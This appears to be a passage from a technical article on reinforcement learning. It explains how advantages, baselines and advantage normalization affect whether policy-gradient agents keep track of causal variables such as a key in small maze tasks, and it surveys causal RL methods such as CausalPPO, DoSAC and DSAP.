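For moving right with the key, the three alternatives have an average Q-value of

(0.416 · 0.662 + 0.084 · 0 + 0.084 · 0.038) / 0.584 ≈ 0.477,

so the advantage is 0.584 · (1 − 0.477) ≈ 0.305, as in the table. For the same move without the key, the alternatives average 0.758, and the advantage is 0.916 · (0 − 0.758) ≈ −0.695.

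An agent that trains on raw Q-values gives the first of these moves a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. A weight of 0 means no push at all, so walking to the door without the key does nothing to discourage that move. The difference between the two training rules grows as the policy improves:

| How often the agent takes the best action | Right with key: Q-value | Right with key: advantage | Right without key: Q-value | Right without key: advantage | Left without key: advantage |
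|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 | −0.657 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.118 | 0 | −0.882 | −0.608 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 | −0.456 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.015 | 0 | −0.985 | −0.321 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 | −0.235 |

In the last row, a mistaken walk to the door counts more than 160 times as much as a routine one. Suau concludes that advantages offset the overrepresentation of routine experience, making the network less likely to ignore the key.

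The last column shows that going back for the key has a negative advantage in every row, even though it is the right decision. A value estimate based on location alone predicts a return of nearly 1 at location 6, so any visit without the key turns out worse than predicted. When the agent turns back on 90% of these visits, the update after each turn back makes that choice slightly less likely. It still learns to turn back only because the one visit in ten when it walks to the door produces a much larger update in the opposite direction. If the value estimate also depended on whether the agent has the key, turning back would have a positive advantage of about 0.08.

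For the agents in the table, the value estimate no longer depends on the key, but the policy still does, since the agents turn back without it.

### The average update stays the same

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all actions in a state always add up to 1, so the effects of subtracting the same amount for every action cancel out on average. The factor 1 − p therefore can't change what an agent learns on average. Suau acknowledges that his argument wouldn't matter if agents followed the exact gradient, so any benefit must depend on learning from limited samples.

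For example, when an agent at location 6 has the key and moves right 90% of the time, each right move contributes its weight times 0.1 to the update of the log-odds of moving right. Each left move contributes its weight times −0.9.

| Weight used in training | Push from one right move | Push from one left move | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | +0.1 | −0.855 | +0.0045 |
| Advantage | +0.0006 | +0.0396 | +0.0045 |

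With Q-values, the average push is correct only because large pushes in opposite directions nearly cancel. There is a 35% chance that the agent never moves left in 10 visits, and the average push is then 0.1, about 22 times too strong. This makes the agent more likely to move right, so the next batch is even more likely to contain only right moves. With advantages, the same batch would hardly change the policy.

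Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this feedback in a problem with three slot machine arms that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy initially chose the worst arm about 88% of the time. They compared two baselines set equally far above and below the one that minimizes noise in the gradient estimates, so that both gave equally noisy estimates. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the arm that pays 0.7. Every run ended at the best arm when the baseline was the higher one or the policy's value. Some runs also got stuck with the baseline that minimizes noise, so noise reduction can't explain the difference.

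Chung and colleagues call agents' behavior under low baselines *committal*. A low baseline makes most outcomes look good, so the agent repeats whatever it has just done. Training on raw Q-values is equivalent to using a baseline of zero, which is low whenever returns are mostly positive. They found the same pattern in a four-room grid with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where agents with lower baselines became predictable sooner and tended to get stuck.

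*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger updates for rarely chosen actions. Suppose the agent happens to sample the same inferior action t times in a row. Without a baseline, the probability of choosing anything else shrinks exponentially, so the agent may never try another action. With the value as a baseline, that probability shrinks no faster than 1/t. Since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, the agent is certain to try something else eventually. This can take a long time. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, a policy that started with 88% probability on the second-best action needed about 8 million updates to escape.

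These results explain why advantages keep an agent from committing too quickly, but not why a network would keep track of the key. The policies in the proofs have a separate adjustable number for every state and action, so they can't drop a variable. For problems with more than one state, Mei and colleagues also assume that training can start in any state. In Key2Door, that would include starting at location 6 without the key, which would supply the missing exceptions.

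Theorem 1 suggests a second way advantages could protect the network. As a pair's probability approaches 1, its advantage approaches 0, so routine trips almost stop changing the weights. The network could then keep what it learned while exploring. But this can't repair a habit that has already formed. If the agent always has the key at location 6 and always moves right, that move has an advantage of 0, so training on it won't teach the network to use the key again.

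### What the agents learned

Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy gradient method. One version of each used Q-values and the other used advantages. He tested them in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, with 10 random seeds each.

PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered mazes, while those trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. REINFORCE gave similar results, so the difference is less likely to come from something specific to PPO, such as its clipping rule.

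Suau also measured how much the agents' action probabilities changed when he changed a single variable. In Key2Door, he compared the probabilities with and without the key at each location after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 steps. Agents trained on advantages relied on the key more than those trained on Q-values. In the T-Maze, he swapped the signal. After 100,000 steps, agents trained on advantages still used the signal throughout the maze, while those trained on Q-values largely ignored it after the start.

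The T-Maze agents trained on advantages also kept using many of the maze's equally short routes, unlike those trained on Q-values. They could therefore reach the same cells after either signal, which gave them broader data without anyone adding it. Because the learning rule also changed the data, the T-Maze result doesn't show that a better rule can make up for narrow data.

Diversion is a better test of whether a network could learn to use the row from routine trips alone, since its best route never enters the bottom row. In Diversion, too, the agents trained on advantages kept using the row digit, unlike those trained on Q-values. But agents make some detours before they settle, so even this result doesn't show that routine trips alone would be enough.

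If unrepresentative batches cause the problem, larger batches should help. They improved the performance of PPO with Q-values on the detours in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the T-Maze. This may be because a larger batch captures more exceptions only if the policy still produces them. For a Key2Door agent that takes the best action 80% of the time, a batch with 16 visits to location 6 has a 5% chance of including one without the key, compared with 38% for a batch with 160 visits. In the T-Maze, once the agent always takes separate routes for the two signals, a batch of any size contains no exceptions.

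### Does normalization explain PPO's earlier failure?

Developers rarely train PPO on raw Q-values. The PPO agents that Suau and colleagues had tested earlier used advantages and still failed on the detours, which seems to contradict the new results. Suau's hypothesis is that *normalization* was to blame. Many implementations, as *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes, rescale the advantages in each small training batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation σ:

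Ã = (A − mean) / σ.

Suau argues that normalization removes the scaling effect in his theorem. In the altered Key2Door maze, PPO agents did poorly with normalization and well without it.

The experiment supports the hypothesis, but the explanation needs refining. The two invented batches below each contain 32 visits to location 6 by an agent that takes the best action 90% of the time. In the ordinary batch, the agent always has the key and moves right 29 times and left three times. In the other batch, it lacks the key on one of the visits when it moves right.

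| Situation and move | Original advantage | Normalized, ordinary batch | Normalized, batch with one exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, right | 0.006 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Key, left | −0.044 | −3.1 | −0.08 |
| No key, right | −0.994 | Not in batch | −5.5 |

After normalization, the exception still has about 27 times the weight of a routine move. Normalization shifts every sample in a batch by the same amount and divides it by the same number, so the differences between samples keep their proportions. *SeeUPO* (2026) uses this fact to prove, for its own type of policy update, that normalizing a whole batch doesn't change which policy is best for that batch.

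Normalization makes the routine moves in an ordinary batch count more than 50 times as much as before, and at this stage nearly every batch is ordinary. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a simple example of the same effect, in which advantages of (0, 0, ε, 2ε) and (0, 0, 1, 2) become identical after normalization, however small ε is. So the updates no longer fade as the policy settles, and routine trips keep changing the network. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and real batches also mix visits to different locations.

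Normalization may also weaken exploration. Suau's agents had an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01. At location 6 with the key, moving right is worth only 0.05 more than moving left, so the bonus has a noticeable influence. In the ordinary batch, normalization widens that gap to 3.4, which makes the bonus negligible. Agents without normalization may have done better partly because they acted more randomly.

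Research on language models supports the idea that normalization keeps updates large. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve. Removing normalization left the training reward about the same, but kept the advantages small and improved the model's score on a separate math competition. They also point out that subtracting the mean can turn a small positive advantage into a negative one, which discourages an action that did better than expected. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also warns that when nearly all rewards are alike, dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes the updates far too large.

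The effect may matter little in some settings, however. *Magistral* (2025) compared normalizing within a small batch, normalizing within the answers to one question, and not normalizing, and found no significant difference in its language model's test performance. None of these language-model studies tested whether a model had learned a false correlation from its own routine.

Suau draws no conclusions about complex environments, because he tested only the three small mazes. He also says that advantages don't guarantee a causal representation. His theorem assumes that Q reflects the full state, which is reasonable if the agent measures Q from actual returns. If a network estimates Q, the estimate can leave out the key too. PPO is somewhere in between, since it combines observed rewards with predictions from its value network.

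### Hiding the misleading features

Other methods use causal knowledge more directly. The simplest is to hide misleading features from the agent. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with CausalPPO, a version of PPO whose networks receive only features that the designers have marked as causal. The task is CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, with eight features added to the usual four. The extra features indicated the best action during training but were pure noise in the test.

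| Version of CartPole | Ordinary PPO, training | Ordinary PPO, test | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Long pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

CausalPPO's scores stayed nearly the same because it never observed the features that changed. With the heavy pole, it did worse in training than ordinary PPO, which could use those features. The researchers created the misleading correlation and specified which features CausalPPO should ignore, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can find misleading features by itself.

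The same method would work in "Watch the Time", where designers could hide the useless clock. It wouldn't help in the T-Maze or Key2Door, because the misleading feature there is the agent's location, which the agent needs to act. The designers would have to make the network keep using the signal or the key as well, and hiding other features doesn't do that.

da Costa Cunha and colleagues also tested a method for hidden facts that stay fixed throughout an episode, such as whether a deck of cards contains mostly high or low cards. A second network learns to infer the fact from the agent's history, and the policy and value estimates then use its answer. Across four tasks, the average success rate rose from 74.7% for ordinary PPO to 98.7%, about the same as for an agent that knew the fact.

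The signal in the T-Maze also stays fixed throughout an episode, so a similar network could learn to report it at every step. This would encourage the agent to keep track of the signal. But if the network trained only on settled routes, it could learn to infer the signal from the agent's location, which would make it wrong on the ice.

### Adjusting for a hidden influence

Vo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, address a hidden influence on the agent's actions. Their method, DoSAC, modifies the off-policy algorithm SAC. In their causal graph, a hidden factor affects both the previous action, which helped produce the current state, and the current action. This opens a back-door path between state and action. To close it, they want a policy that averages over possible pasts:

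π(a | do(s)) = Σ p(a | s, s′, a′) · p(s′, a′), where the sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′.

In the experiments, the hidden influence was random noise added to the agents' actions. After training with this noise, agents performed simulated movement tasks without it. DoSAC scored 2,361 with a humanoid and 2,252 with a four-legged robot, while SAC scored 1,079 and 1,553. With the noise still present, both did much worse, and their humanoid scores were closer, at 525 for DoSAC and 421 for SAC.

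It isn't clear that the causal adjustment produced these gains. The formula requires pasts drawn independently of the current state, but the algorithm uses a network to guess the past from the current state. If its estimates were exact, it would compute

Σ p(a | s, s′, a′) · p(s′, a′ | s) = p(a | s),

which is the ordinary policy without any adjustment. The extra network may have helped in some other way, for example by allowing a more flexible policy.

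Guessing the past from the present would not help in the T-Maze. An agent on the upper route would infer that it had seen a green signal, which is the same mistake it makes on the ice. Vo and colleagues also prove that DoSAC reduces to ordinary SAC when there is no hidden confounder. Nothing hidden influences the T-Maze agent's actions, so DoSAC would have nothing to adjust for.

### Learning the causal graph

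A method that learns which variables affect which others addresses the problem more directly. *DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to reach goals that can change after training. The method is meant to correct for hidden features of the environment, such as an object's shape, that affect both the current state and the goal. It uses recorded transitions to estimate a causal graph of how the action and each state variable affect the variables at the next step, then uses the graph to simplify the state and choose actions.

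Researchers tested DSAP and SAC on a simulated robot arm after changing the shape of a block it had to lift, raising the friction of a table it had to wipe, and altering the shapes and colors of blocks it had to stack. DSAP succeeded in 94.6%, 96.9% and 89.9% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 21% to 26% for SAC. When given a deliberately wrong graph, DSAP's success rates fell to 77.4%, 75.6% and 81.3%, so the content of the graph mattered.

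These changes came from the environment, but a correct graph could also protect against correlations that a policy creates. Wang and colleagues prove that if the graph is correct, their simplified state keeps every variable that affects the reward, directly or through other variables. In Key2Door, that would include the key.

The right graph is hard to learn from the agent's own data. The proof requires the state to consist of separate, observable variables. It also assumes *faithfulness*, which roughly means that every real influence shows up as a statistical dependence in the data. A settled policy in Key2Door can violate this assumption. If the agent always has the key at location 6, the data has no examples of being there without it, so the method can't learn from them that the key affects the reward. The method also favors graphs with few arrows, so it may omit the arrow from the key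 to the reward.

Wang and colleagues warn that random actions often fail to reach the later stages of a long task, and recommend improving the policy while learning the graph. In Key2Door, a better policy would reach the door more often but would almost never arrive without the key. Learning the graph would still require some trips that reach the door without the key, either from exploration or from early records.
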